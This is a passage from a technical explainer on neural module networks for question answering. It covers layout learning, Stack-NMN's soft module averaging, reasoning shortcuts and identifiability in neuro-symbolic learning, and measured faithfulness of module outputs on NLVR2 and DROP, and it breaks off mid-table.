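The 2016 system could choose only among layouts that the parser had proposed. The 2017 system of Hu and colleagues, called N2NMN, removed that limit by writing the layout as a sequence of modules, much as a translation system writes a sentence. In N2NMN's vocabulary, a layout for "Are all the dogs black?" could be `eq_count(find(), filter(find()))`. The system writes each module after its inputs, an order called reverse Polish notation:

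`find  find  filter  eq_count`

The modules run from left to right. Each `find` produces a map, `filter` replaces the latest map with a narrower one, and `eq_count` compares the two remaining maps. Brackets are unnecessary because each module takes a fixed number of inputs.

One LSTM reads the question, and another outputs the modules one by one. At each step, the second LSTM computes a probability for every possible next module, and the probability of a whole layout is the product of its modules' probabilities. It also assigns weights to the words of the question, which determine what the module should look for. The layout shows the modules' names but not these weights. In one example, a find module that was supposed to locate a "metallic red thing" also had weight on the word "right". Hu and colleagues suggest that the module could use this to search the left half of the image first, since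 a later module would look to the right of whatever it found.

Training this system from scratch was difficult, so Hu and colleagues trained it in two stages, beginning with expert layouts. These are correct layouts supplied by people or by the dataset's generator. For CLEVR, hand-written rules converted the dataset's programs into N2NMN's modules.

1. The system learned to reproduce the expert layouts. It minimised −log p(expert layout | question) plus the loss on the answer that the expert layout produced.
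2. Hu and colleagues removed the expert layouts and continued with the policy gradient, so the system could try other layouts.

N2NMN reached 78.9% on CLEVR after the first stage and 83.7% after the second. (Mascharka and colleagues list it at 88.8% in the comparison given earlier, but the figure is 83.7% in the 2017 paper and two later comparisons.) The largest gain was on questions that compare colours, from 52.5% to 82.8%. In one example, the system learned to insert a filter module that removed stray attention from the background before a comparison. An expert layout therefore does not always work best with the modules as they actually behave.

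Johnson and colleagues built a similar layout predictor, which they called a program generator. They explained that training the generator and the modules together from the start is hard because the generator has to find the right layout before the modules perform any definite function, while the modules have to learn from layouts that may not match the question. They therefore trained the generator on a small number of expert layouts, then trained the modules on the layouts it predicted, and finally adjusted both with REINFORCE, using a reward that depended only on whether the answer was right.

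| Expert layouts used | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|
| 9,000 | 88.6% |
| 18,000 | 95.4% |
| about 700,000 | 96.9% |

Training the generator on 18,000 expert layouts, under 3% of those available, worked almost as well as training it on the full set. The generator can't just have memorised these layouts, because CLEVR has about 450,000 distinct programs.

However, the generator picked up patterns specific to its training questions. After training on short questions only, the system reached 95.9% on short questions but 55.3% on long ones, below the 64.3% of a network without modules. The predicted layouts tended to refer to the right objects but stop too soon. For example, one question asked for the number of big rubber objects in front of a grey thing or in front of a rubber sphere. The generator left out the second "in front of", so the system counted the sphere itself and answered 2 instead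 of 1. A person could diagnose this error from the layout without looking inside any module.

The 2025 survey *Visual Question Answering* credits these two 2017 systems with making module networks trainable end to end through reinforcement learning. But this was only the last stage of their training on CLEVR, and their best results depended on expert layouts.

### Running every module and averaging the results

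Another approach avoids making a discrete choice during training. Stack-NMN (Hu et al., 2018) runs every module at every step and takes a weighted average of the results. The weights come from a softmax, so they vary smoothly and backpropagation can adjust them.

Averaging over modules takes more computation than choosing one. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* discusses a choice between two different kinds of network and points out that there is no meaningful network halfway between them. The only way to average is to run both, which defeats the purpose of using a smooth approximation to save work. Stack-NMN does this extra work, running nine modules, including a NoOp module that does nothing, where a discrete layout would run one.

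A component called the controller replaces the layout predictor. Each step proceeds as follows.

1. The controller combines an encoding of the question with the textual parameter c from the previous step.
2. A small network and a softmax turn the result into one weight per module.
3. The controller computes the new c from the words of the question.
4. Every module runs, using the same c and its own copy of the stored maps.
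5. The system averages the resulting copies according to the module weights.

The maps are stored in a stack, a pile in which only the top item is accessible. A module takes its inputs off the top (pops them) and puts its output back on top (pushes it). Compare, for instance, pops two maps, so it can use something found several steps earlier. A pointer p marks the top of the stack, with a 1 at the top slot and 0 everywhere else. If A_i is the map in slot i, the two operations are:

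```
push z:   move p up one slot, then  A_i := A_i · (1 − p_i) + z · p_i
pop z:    z := Σ A_i · p_i,  then move p down one slot
```

These are only sums and products, so backpropagation works through them. After all the modules have run, the new stack and pointer are

```
A_next = Σ w_m · A_m          p_next = softmax( Σ w_m · p_m )
```

where w_m is the weight of module m, and A_m and p_m are the stack and pointer it produced. The softmax is there to keep the pointer close to a single 1 among zeros. A plain softmax would not do this, since it turns (1, 0, 0) into about (0.58, 0.21, 0.21), so the values have to be scaled up first. The final answer also combines several steps: the system adds up the scores from Answer and Compare at every step, multiplied by their weights.

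### One step with numbers

Suppose a picture shows a black dog, a brown dog and a black cat, and the question is how many of the dogs are black. An earlier Find step has marked the dogs, so the map on top of the stack is (0.9, 0.9, 0.1). The parameter c encodes "black", and the right module is Filter, which keeps the smaller of each animal's old weight and its weight for "black". The numbers below are invented. The three modules shown leave the pointer where it was, so only the top map changes, and the other six modules have negligible weights.

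| | Black dog | Brown dog | Black cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter's output | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Transform's output | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| NoOp's output (the old map) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Average with weights 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Average with weights 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

Scores of 4.6, 0 and 0 would produce the first set of weights. The brown dog then gets 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.11. The averaged map is almost exactly Filter's output, so it is accurate to say that the system ran Filter.

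With the second set of weights, the brown dog gets 0.38, most of it from NoOp. The map is no longer Filter's output, which gave the brown dog only 0.10, so it would be wrong to blame Filter for leaving the dog partly marked. But Filter still has the highest weight, and Hu and colleagues' diagrams show the highest-weighted module at each step, so a diagram of this step would look the same as before. The readable layout now only approximates what the system computed.

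Mixing is more disruptive when the modules move the pointer differently. Find pushes a map without popping one, while Filter leaves the height of the stack unchanged. If each has a weight of one half, the averaged pointer is split between two slots. The next module to pop a map then receives a blend of the maps in both slots, unless the softmax concentrates the pointer on one of them.

The trained weights were usually close to 0 or 1. Hu and colleagues measured their entropy, which is 0 when one module has all the weight and 0.69 when two modules share it equally. Without expert layouts, the average entropy was 0.082, which corresponds to over 98% of the weight on one module. But the average would be about the same if one module had all the weight in 88% of the steps and two modules shared it equally in the other 12%.

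At test time, they also set the highest module weight to 1 and the rest to 0. Accuracy on CLEVR fell three to four points, to 90.0%, so for a small share of questions the displayed layout would not have produced the right answer by itself. With expert layouts, accuracy fell nearly two points, to 94.8%. That drop is harder to explain, because the average entropy in that model was only 0.000075, which means at most about one step in 9,000 could have split its weight evenly between modules. Either the tiny leftover weights mattered or the change affected something else.

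### Accuracy without expert layouts

Hu and colleagues compared four systems on CLEVR, with and without expert layouts.

| System | With expert layouts | Without |
|---|---|---|
| N2NMN (2017) | 83.7% | 69.0% |
| Johnson and colleagues' system (2017) | 96.9% | did not converge |
| Transparency by Design (2018) | 99.1% | not supported |
| Stack-NMN (2018) | 96.5% | 93.0% |

The fairest comparison is within each row, since the systems also differ in other ways, such as the network that supplies their image features. Without expert layouts, N2NMN scored almost 15 points lower, while Stack-NMN scored only 3.5 points lower. This suggests that much of the difficulty came from learning through discrete choices. In *Structure Learning for Neural Module Networks*, Pahuja, Fu and colleagues (2019) obtained 91.4% with their own implementation of Stack-NMN, a little below the original result but still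 far above N2NMN trained from scratch.

Without expert layouts, N2NMN scored 69.0% overall, but it had learned less about combining steps than that score suggests. On questions asking whether two objects share a size, colour, material or shape, Hu and colleagues reported scores between 48.6% and 53.9%, about chance for yes-or-no questions. With expert layouts followed by policy search, the same four scores were between 82.8% and 92.6%. An attention network with no modules also scored 68.5% overall, almost the same as N2NMN without expert layouts.

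Policy search from scratch can succeed on simpler problems. N2NMN reached 96.2% on SHAPES without expert layouts and 100% with them. Learning a layout from answers is also easier once the modules work. Johnson and colleagues kept their trained modules fixed and adjusted only the program generator, using questions that people had written about CLEVR images and no expert layouts. Accuracy on such questions rose from 54.0% to 66.6%, while the best network without modules rose from 50.4% to 57.6% with the same additional data. Adjusting only the generator also raised accuracy on long questions from 55.3% to 77.8%. Both times, a good layout produced a right answer often enough for the reward to be informative. When the modules are untrained, even the correct layout gives a poor answer, so the reward doesn't distinguish it from a wrong layout.

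Stack-NMN also starts with untrained modules, but at every step backpropagation computes how changing each module's weight would affect the loss, so the system can improve without first drawing a complete correct layout by chance. When Hu and colleagues also trained Stack-NMN to locate an object from a description, its accuracy on questions without expert layouts rose slightly, from 93.0% to 93.9%.

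Expert layouts from a parser made little difference to Stack-NMN's accuracy on photographs. It scored 66.0% with them and 65.5% without them on the original VQA dataset, and 64.0% and 64.1% on the second version. Since most of these questions need few steps, a system can do well on them without finding a good layout.

Pahuja and colleagues also learned part of the modules' internal design. Each of their modules combined its inputs using a weighted mixture of six operations: minimum, maximum, sum, product, and keeping only the first or the second input. During training, they first rewarded the controller for spreading its weights across modules and later for concentrating them on one. The version with nine modules scored 89.9% on CLEVR without expert layouts, 1.5 points below their Stack-NMN. They still decided how many inputs each module took and whether it produced a map or contributed to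 the answer, but they numbered the modules instead of naming them.

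## Does training on final answers settle what each module does?

Training on final answers settles what a module does only if every other set of module behaviours would get some training question wrong. Statisticians call such behaviour identifiable. Even with unlimited data and a system that never gives a wrong answer, the behaviour may not be identifiable, because two modules can divide the work differently from what their names suggest and still produce the right answer together.

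### Exchanging "dog" and "black"

Suppose the words "dog" and "black" appear in a training set only in the question "Is there a black dog?", with the layout `exists(filter[black](find[dog]))`. As in Hu and colleagues' 2018 system, `filter[black]` takes the smaller of its own weight and the weight it receives from `find[dog]` at each image location. The table uses invented weights to compare the intended behaviour with a case where the two modules swap jobs, so that `find[dog]` detects black things and `filter[black]` detects dogs.

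| | Black dog | Brown dog | Black cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| find[dog] detects dogs | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| filter[black] detects black things | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Result** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| find[dog] detects black things | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| filter[black] detects dogs | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Result** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The exists module receives the same map either way, so the answer and the loss are the same too. This holds for every possible picture, because the smaller of two numbers doesn't depend on their order. Training on more pictures with the same question would therefore not settle what each module does.

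If a dataset has k such word pairs and each word has its own weights, as in the 2015 system, each pair can be exchanged independently of the others, so 2^k assignments of function to modules fit the data equally well. With ten pairs there are 1,024, and only one matches all the names. A single Find module shared by all words might make these exchanges depend on one another, especially if similar words have similar vectors, but the intended assignment would still score no better on the training objective.

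Instead of the two modules exchanging jobs, find[dog] could do both and leave filter[black] nothing to remove. To count all the options, suppose every animal is a black or brown dog or cat, each picture shows one animal, and each module either marks it or doesn't. Both modules must mark a black dog. For each of the other three kinds of animal, at least one module must leave it unmarked, which can happen in three ways. So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments fit the answers, including the intended one.

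The question "Is there a dog?" removes the ambiguity about find[dog] if the pictures include the right animals. A find[dog] that detects black things produces a wrong "no" for a picture of a brown dog, but the correct answer for a black dog. With all four kinds of animal in the pictures, the extra question fixes find[dog] and leaves 4 of the 27 assignments. These differ only in what filter[black] does with cats, which doesn't affect any answer because find[dog] never marks a cat. Adding "Is there a cat?" and "Is there a black cat?" determines what filter[black] does with cats.

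Reusing a module in several layouts doesn't guarantee that it does what its name says. Suppose training includes "Is there a black dog?" and "Is there a black cat?" but never asks about dogs or cats in general. Then find[dog] and filter[black] can't swap roles, because filter[black] has to keep both dogs and cats. But the answers would still be correct if find[dog] marked only black dogs, find[cat] marked only black cats, and filter[black] did nothing.

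### Reasoning shortcuts

Researchers in neuro-symbolic learning have a general theory of this problem. In the systems they study, a neural network predicts concepts from an input, such as whether a street scene contains a pedestrian, and a fixed logical rule derives the answer from those concepts. As with module networks, training usually supplies only the answers. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a distribution over concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts.

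Their example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops the car every time it should, because "or" treats its two inputs alike. This error becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would drive towards pedestrians.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, express the definition as a relabelling. Let g be the true concept values for an input, such as (dog, not black). Let α(g) be the values that the network outputs, and let β be the rule that turns concept values into an answer. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if it changes at least one g and yet

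`β(α(g)) = β(g)   for every g that occurs in training`

To count the shortcuts, go through the set A of all relabellings that the network could learn, count those that satisfy this equation, and subtract one for the intended relabelling, which changes nothing:

`number of shortcuts = Σ_{α in A} 1[ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in training ] − 1`

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The 2023 version of the formula doesn't subtract 1. When training covers every combination of concepts and the network can learn any relabelling, each answer shared by M combinations multiplies the number of relabellings that fit by M^M. For the black dog, one combination gives "yes" and three give "no", so 1¹ × 3³ = 27 relabellings fit, and 26 of them are shortcuts. If the concepts are two bits and the answer is whether they differ, two combinations give each answer, so 2² × 2² = 16 relabellings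 fit, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

The formula assumes that each input has one definite set of true concept values, that those values determine the answer, and that the system's rule is correct. It also covers only deterministic shortcuts, in which each combination of true values always yields the same output. A network could instead spread its probability over several relabellings. However, a 2025 theorem shows that if there are no deterministic shortcuts, a network that fits the answers perfectly with unlimited data must have the right concepts. The theorem requires that splitting probability between concept values with different answers always leaves the system less confident than choosing one of them, which is true of the usual probabilistic rules.

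Attention maps halfway between the two assignments would show that the data leave the choice open, but training can discourage them. In the black-dog example, two such maps would each give the brown dog 0.5. The result would also be 0.5 instead of 0.1, which makes the answer worse, so training pushes the modules towards one assignment or the other. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the same effect in systems that treat their concepts as independent, which end up with a single assignment and no evidence for preferring it. A sharp attention map is therefore not a sign that the module has learned the right function.

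Checking that no two concepts can be swapped isn't enough to rule out shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, and some symmetries involve more than two concepts. Suppose a system learns to recognise hand signs only from who won each game of rock-paper-scissors. Swapping rock and paper would give wrong winners. But if the system takes rock for paper, paper for scissors and scissors for rock, it still gets every winner right while misidentifying every hand.

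### The proved effect of each remedy

Each remedy adds a condition that a relabelling has to satisfy. The conditions below come from Marconato and colleagues' 2023 paper, and the last column applies them to the black dog.

| Remedy | Added condition | Assignments left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 27 |
| Reconstruction: the system must also rebuild the input from its concepts | different kinds of animal get different outputs | 6 |
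| Training on another task | "Is there a dog?" also gets the right answer | 4 |
| Concept labels for one module | find[dog] matches its labels | 4 |
| Concept labels for both modules | both modules match their labels | 1 |
| Disentanglement | each module's output depends only on its own concept | 1 |

Reconstruction prevents different concepts from collapsing into one, but it still allows six assignments, including one that swaps "dog" and "black". The proof for reconstruction also assumes that the network separates the concepts from everything else that affects the picture, such as lighting. Labels for both modules rule out every shortcut only if they cover all combinations of concepts. Otherwise, a sufficiently flexible network could match the labelled combinations and still be wrong about the rest.

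Asking "Is there a dog?" is as effective as labelling the output of find[dog] because the answer depends on that output alone. Other extra tasks may leave the ambiguity in place. In their 2025 introduction, Marconato and colleagues consider a system that recognises handwritten digits and is trained on just two pairs, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2. Giving it both the sum and the product of each pair leaves four assignments that fit, because taking 4 for 5 and 5 for 4 changes neither result, and the same goes for 3 and 2. The introduction states incorrectly that only the correct assignment remains. Also asking which digit is larger would rule out the other three.

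Disentanglement is easy for digits in separate images, because a designer can apply the same network to each image separately. It is much harder for concepts like "dog" and "black", which can occupy the same pixels. The introduction also covers two less demanding remedies: rewarding the network for using all concepts about equally often, and penalising overconfident concept predictions. Neither has been proven to reduce the number of shortcuts.

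The count covers possible shortcuts and doesn't measure how often training leads to them. To test this, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system on data that covered every combination of concepts, and examined 30 nearly perfect models of each kind. Every model learned a shortcut when the task was to say whether the number of ones among three bits was odd, even though the models received the bits themselves as input. Between 83% and 100% of models learned one when the task was to add two handwritten digits. With disentanglement, no model learned a shortcut in either task.

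Disentanglement did not ensure that systems learned the digits when most digit pairs were missing from training. The researchers next trained disentangled systems on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Measured by F1, which combines precision and recall, two of the three kinds of system scored over 98 out of 100 on the sums, but all three scored below 1 on the digits. No single remedy worked for all three. Combining reconstruction, concept labels and the reward for varied concepts raised one system's digit score to 96, but another's to only 47.

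On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, the tested system scored 71 on the driving actions and 39 on the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 61 and lowered the action score to 68. The labels were poor for some concepts, notably those needed for turning left.

### When modules can be recovered

Some combinations of data and design determine what each part computes. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues present a 2023 theorem by Wang and colleagues for systems that apply one network separately to each of k inputs. The theorem requires each concept, when repeated k times, to give a different answer. Addition meets this condition, since two 3s make 6 and two 4s make 8, but checking whether two bits differ doesn't, because two 0s and two 1s both give "no".

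If the condition holds, the error on concepts is at most proportional to the k-th root of the error on answers, so this bound shrinks more slowly than the answer error. For two digits (k = 2), an answer error of 1% gives a bound proportional to √0.01 = 0.1, and cutting the bound by a factor of 10 requires cutting the answer error by a factor of 100. The experiment with 16 digit pairs shows that a suitable rule can't make up for missing combinations.

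Giving each module a separate input can also be enough to settle what each module does in simple cases. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a network with two blocks, each of which receives one number, and a later layer that combines the blocks' outputs. After the researchers trained the network on a Gaussian (bell-shaped) function of both numbers, each block computed a quadratic function of its own number, as the formula for a Gaussian requires. Neither block could compute the other's function, because it didn't receive the other's number.

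Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, proved a more general result for modules without names. In their setting, a "teacher" network has a pool of modules, each a table of weights, and adds up a few of them in different proportions to create the network for each task. A "student" of the same design receives only the inputs and outputs of each task and has to learn modules of its own. If it fits the training tasks perfectly, with unlimited data, it will also fit every new combination of the teacher's modules under three main conditions:

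- Every module occurs in at least one training task.
- The training tasks connect all the modules, so that no group of modules occurs only apart from the rest.
- The student has as many modules and hidden units as the teacher.

The number of training tasks needed grows only in proportion to the number of modules, although the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

The training tasks need to connect the modules as well as include each one. Suppose there are six modules and the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. Those tasks cover every module, but the student may still fail on a task that combines 1 with 6. A network's hidden units have no natural order, so the student can store modules 1 to 3 with the units in one order and modules 4 to 6 with them in another. Each group works by itself, but adding module 1 to module 6 mixes weights that belong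 to different units. Training on 3 with 4 as well forces the two orders to agree.

Even when all the conditions hold, the student recovers the teacher's modules only up to a linear transformation. For example, its first module could be the sum of the teacher's first two modules, and its second could be their difference. Half the sum of the student's two modules equals the teacher's first module, so the student can still build every combination, but neither of its modules matches a single module in the teacher. Perfect performance on new combinations therefore doesn't guarantee that a name such as "find dogs" would fit any one module. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which concerns the reasoning steps of language models, proves a stronger result in which, under certain conditions, the modules can be recovered up to relabelling, so each one is separate and only its name remains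 undetermined.

In the experiments of Schug and colleagues, the student's modules matched the teacher's closely when the training tasks connected the modules, and less well when they didn't. A student slightly larger than the teacher learned better than one of the same size, because training found a good solution more easily. But when each task used a module either fully or not at all, the match became noticeably worse once the student had more than eight times the teacher's hidden units and twice its modules. The researchers also note that their theorem describes perfect solutions, and that they can't guarantee ordinary training will reach one.

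### Which assumptions real module networks break

Neural module networks break most of these assumptions, usually in ways that leave the modules more freedom.

The theory of reasoning shortcuts assumes a fixed, correct rule for turning concepts into answers. In a module network, the modules that count, compare or describe are often trained too, so a later module can compensate for an earlier one. For pictures of a single animal, find[dog] could mark everything except dogs if the exists module learned to output "yes" for an empty map. The count for the black dog excludes this possibility by assuming that exists works as intended. If the system also learns its layouts, the rule itself can change from question to question.

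The theory also assumes that the true concepts determine the answer and that the system reaches its answer only through concepts. The 2015 system did not meet the latter assumption, since its second network bypassed the modules. Photographs cause a further problem because the modules for some words, such as "full" in the question about the bus, have no definite correct output.

Disentanglement is rarely available, because modules such as find[dog] and filter[black] usually receive the same image features, and in the 2018 system the textual parameter can also carry information about neighbouring words. In Schug and colleagues' theorem, the teacher adds up the modules' weights to form one network, whereas a module network runs its modules one after another and passes on attention maps. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't extend to module networks, even those whose training questions connect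 every word. A designer also can't match the student's size to the "true" find[dog], because nobody knows how many hidden units it has.

The count of shortcuts treats every relabelling that the network could learn as equally available, but some may be much easier for a real network to learn than others, and this may help modules learn the functions they are named for. A module that receives only an attention map can't detect colour, even if assigning it that function would be consistent with the training answers. Starting from image features that already separate animals from colours may also make the intended functions easier to learn. How often trained modules match their names therefore has to be measured.

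Without labels for the intermediate outputs, one partial test is to train several networks from different starting weights and compare their modules, as the 2025 introduction suggests for neuro-symbolic systems. If all the networks answer correctly, but find[dog] marks dogs in some and black things in others, the training data have not settled what the module does. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

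## Do trained modules do what their names say?

On photographs and ordinary text, modules trained only on final answers mostly failed to produce the outputs their names describe. The main evidence comes from Subramanian and colleagues, who in 2020 compared module outputs with their hand-made labels for 536 examples from NLVR2 (photographs) and 215 from DROP (text). Earlier researchers had mostly looked at a few worked examples or asked people how clear the steps seemed. Mascharka and colleagues had measured attention maps, but only on computer-generated scenes.

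They also gave every network the correct layout for each labelled example, so a wrong output from find[dogs] can't result from a parser choosing the wrong module.

### Scoring a module on photographs

The image network builds on LXMERT, a pre-trained network that reads a sentence and an image together. Its object detector proposes 36 boxes per image. Annotators drew the correct boxes for four kinds of module: find, filter, with-relation (which keeps objects that have some relation to others) and relocate (which moves from one thing to another, such as from a dog to its tongue).

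A drawn box and a proposed box rarely coincide exactly. The test treats them as the same object if the area they share is more than half the area they cover together. A module "marks" a box if it gives it a probability above 0.5. Three scores follow:

```
precision = marked boxes that fit a drawn box / all marked boxes
recall    = drawn boxes that some marked box fits / all drawn boxes
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
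```

In the photograph of the black dog and the brown dog, the annotator has drawn a box around each dog. The probabilities from find[dogs] are invented.

| Proposed box | Probability | Marked? | Fits a drawn box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black dog | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Black dog, slightly wider | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| Brown dog | 0.2 | no | yes |
| Sofa | 0.7 | yes | no |

Two of the three marked boxes fit a dog, so precision is 0.67. Only one of the two dogs has a marked box, so recall is 0.5. F1 is 2 × 0.67 × 0.5 / 1.17, or 0.57. Precision counts boxes while recall counts dogs, because several proposed boxes can fit the same dog.

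Subramanian and colleagues computed precision, recall and F1 for each example and then averaged them, so the average F1 can be far below both average precision and average recall. For instance, a module might mark only one of ten dogs in one example (precision 1, recall 0.1), and twenty boxes including the only dog in another (precision 0.05, recall 1). Average precision and recall are then both above 0.5, but the average F1 is 0.14. F1 is more informative than the other two averages because it is low whenever either precision or recall is low in an example.

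### Results on photographs

| Network | Accuracy on answers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT without modules | 71.7% | | | |
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, decontextualised words | 67.3% | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Graph-count, pre-trained modules | 69.6% | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
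| Graph-count, both | 68.7% | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Best attainable | | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The first module network came within half a point of LXMERT in answer accuracy, but its faithfulness F1 was only 0.11. The highest attainable F1 was 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposes no box that fits the one the annotator drew. Someone who read the network's layouts and trusted the module names would have been wrong about most of what the modules selected.

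The first difference between the versions is how they count. Every NLVR2 layout contains a count module near the top, so all the feedback from the answer passes through that module before it reaches find and filter.

Layer-count multiplies each box's image features by its probability, adds up the results, and passes the sum through small trained networks that output a number. The sum therefore carries information about the image as well as the probabilities. LXMERT computes each box's features using the rest of the image, so a single box's features may already contain information about how many dogs there are. If count can get the number from these features, training puts little pressure on find to mark the right boxes. In one published example, find gave most boxes meaningless probabilities, but count still returned the correct answer, three.

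At the other extreme, Sum-count has no trained parameters. It ignores the features and adds up the probabilities. If the right count is 2 and the probabilities add up to 1.2, the error can shrink only if an earlier module raises some of them. F1 rose to 0.28, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. Simple addition has two faults. Twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each count as one object, and three overlapping boxes around one dog count as three dogs. To get the right total, find would have to mark only one of the three boxes or give each a probability of a third, which is below the threshold for being marked. This may be one reason Sum-count had the lowest recall in the table.

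Graph-count, borrowed from earlier work on counting objects, treats boxes as points in a graph and learns to merge those that overlap and ignore those with low probabilities. It has fewer than 300 parameters and doesn't take the image features as input. Using it recovered 1.2 points of accuracy with the same F1 as Sum-count.

### Words that carry the whole sentence

Information can also leak through the word vectors. The vector that `find` receives for one word can reflect the rest of the sentence, as can the textual parameter in Hu and colleagues' 2018 system. In `filter[red](find[car])`, `find` may therefore pick out the red cars by itself.

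Subramanian and colleagues stopped this leak by decontextualising, their term for setting the vectors of all other words to zero before LXMERT computes the module's input. In one example, the original find[llamas] selected none of the llamas in the picture, while the decontextualised version found them. The sentence mentioned eating, and the researchers suggest that the original module was searching for llamas that were eating, which the picture didn't contain.

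Across the test, this raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.33 but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Recall rose from 0.39 to 0.51 while precision fell from 0.37 to 0.29, so the modules marked more of the right boxes but also more wrong ones. The drop in accuracy is unsurprising, because context also helps a system interpret a word.

### Teaching modules their subtask directly

The most obvious remedy is to train a module on examples of its correct output. The NLVR2 training set had no annotated boxes, so Subramanian and colleagues took labels from GQA, another dataset of questions about photographs. They chose questions whose layouts use only find and filter, such as "Are there any red cars?", and labelled each proposed box by comparing it with existing annotations of the same photographs. A box was a positive example if its overlap with a correct box was above 0.75 and a negative one if the overlap was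 below 0.25. They trained the modules on these labels and on the GQA answers before training them on NLVR2.

Pre-training raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.36 with no loss of accuracy. It also improved some modules that had received no labels of their own, such as with-relation, whose F1 rose from 0.37 to 0.42. Somebody had to annotate the photographs to provide the labels.

Decontextualised words alone added 0.05 and pre-training alone added 0.08, but the two remedies together added 0.19 and reached 0.47. A plausible explanation is that they address different problems. A module pre-trained with good labels from GQA can still drift from its intended function on NLVR2 if its input describes the whole sentence, and a module given only the word "car" still has to learn what cars look like.

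Compared with Layer-count, the best version quadrupled F1 and lost 2.5 points of accuracy. Its F1 was still only about half the maximum possible with the detector's boxes. On average, it marked two thirds of the correct boxes, but more than half of the boxes it marked were wrong. Its find module scored 0.52, filter 0.41 and with-relation 0.47. The relocate module scored 0.21, down from 0.27 with Layer-count.

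### Modules that read text

The text half of the test used modules from Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*. They work on attention over the words of a passage and on the numbers and dates in it. For "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?", the layout is

`relocate(find-max-num(filter(find())))`

| Module | Intended behaviour in this example |
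|---|---|
| find | marks every field goal in the passage |
| filter | keeps those in the second quarter |
| find-max-num | keeps the one with the largest number attached |
| relocate | moves from that field goal to the player who kicked it |

Other modules extract numbers and dates, count the marked phrases, compare two events by number or date, and subtract dates.

Sorting and comparison usually involve hard choices, which would block backpropagation. Gupta and colleagues replaced them with calculations on probabilities. Suppose find-num, which looks up the numbers attached to the marked words, gives the number 2 a weight of 0.5, 3 a weight of 0.3 and 4 a weight of 0.2. To find the largest, find-max-num imagines drawing three numbers from this distribution and computes how likely each is to be the biggest:

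```
P(2 is largest) = 0.5³         = 0.125
P(3 is largest) = 0.8³ − 0.5³  = 0.387
P(4 is largest) = 1 − 0.8³     = 0.488
```

The weight shifts towards 4, and every step is smooth enough for training. Taking the maximum involves no learning, so whether find-max-num is right depends on the outputs of find and find-num.

Training all this from answers alone was hard, so Gupta and colleagues added three kinds of help. One was layouts for 2,000 of their 20,000 training questions, supplied by patterns they wrote. Another was module outputs for 1,000 of those 2,000 questions, supplied by a rule of thumb. For "How many yards was the longest touchdown?", the rule finds every occurrence of "touchdown" and treats the number nearest each one as the correct output of find-num.

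The third kind of help needs no labels. Early versions of find-num often linked an event to a number far away in the passage, so the researchers added a penalty:

```
H = − Σ_i log( Σ_j A_ij ),   with j over the numbers within 10 words of word i
```

Here A_ij is the weight that links word i to number j. The penalty is small when most of a word's weight falls on nearby numbers, whichever they are. Similar penalties covered dates and the relocate module. These penalties raised one version's answer score from 57.3 to 73.1, and a version built on the language model BERT failed to train without them. The answer score is an F1 over the words of the answer, separate from the F1 over boxes, and it gives credit for partly correct answers. The labels for module outputs added much less, 1.3 points to one version and 1.1 to the other.

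Gupta and colleagues left out about three quarters of DROP's questions because their modules couldn't express the reasoning required. For example, "Which quarterback threw the most touchdown passes?" requires a separate count for every player, and no combination of their modules does that. The researchers warned that training on such questions damages the modules, because whichever ones are in the parser's chosen layout "get updated to try to perform the reasoning anyway".

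### Results on text

Subramanian and colleagues trained a similar network on the whole of DROP, with layouts for 4,000 questions and added modules for addition and subtraction. Annotators marked the phrases, or spans, that each module should select. The score for one module is a form of cross-entropy:

```
score = − Σ_spans log( total attention on the words of that span )
```

Lower is better. Suppose a passage mentions field goals of 31, 38 and 39 yards, and find[field goal] should mark all three. With invented weights and natural logarithms:

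| | 31 yards | 38 yards | 39 yards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three marked equally | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 3.30 |
| Almost only the longest marked | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 9.23 |

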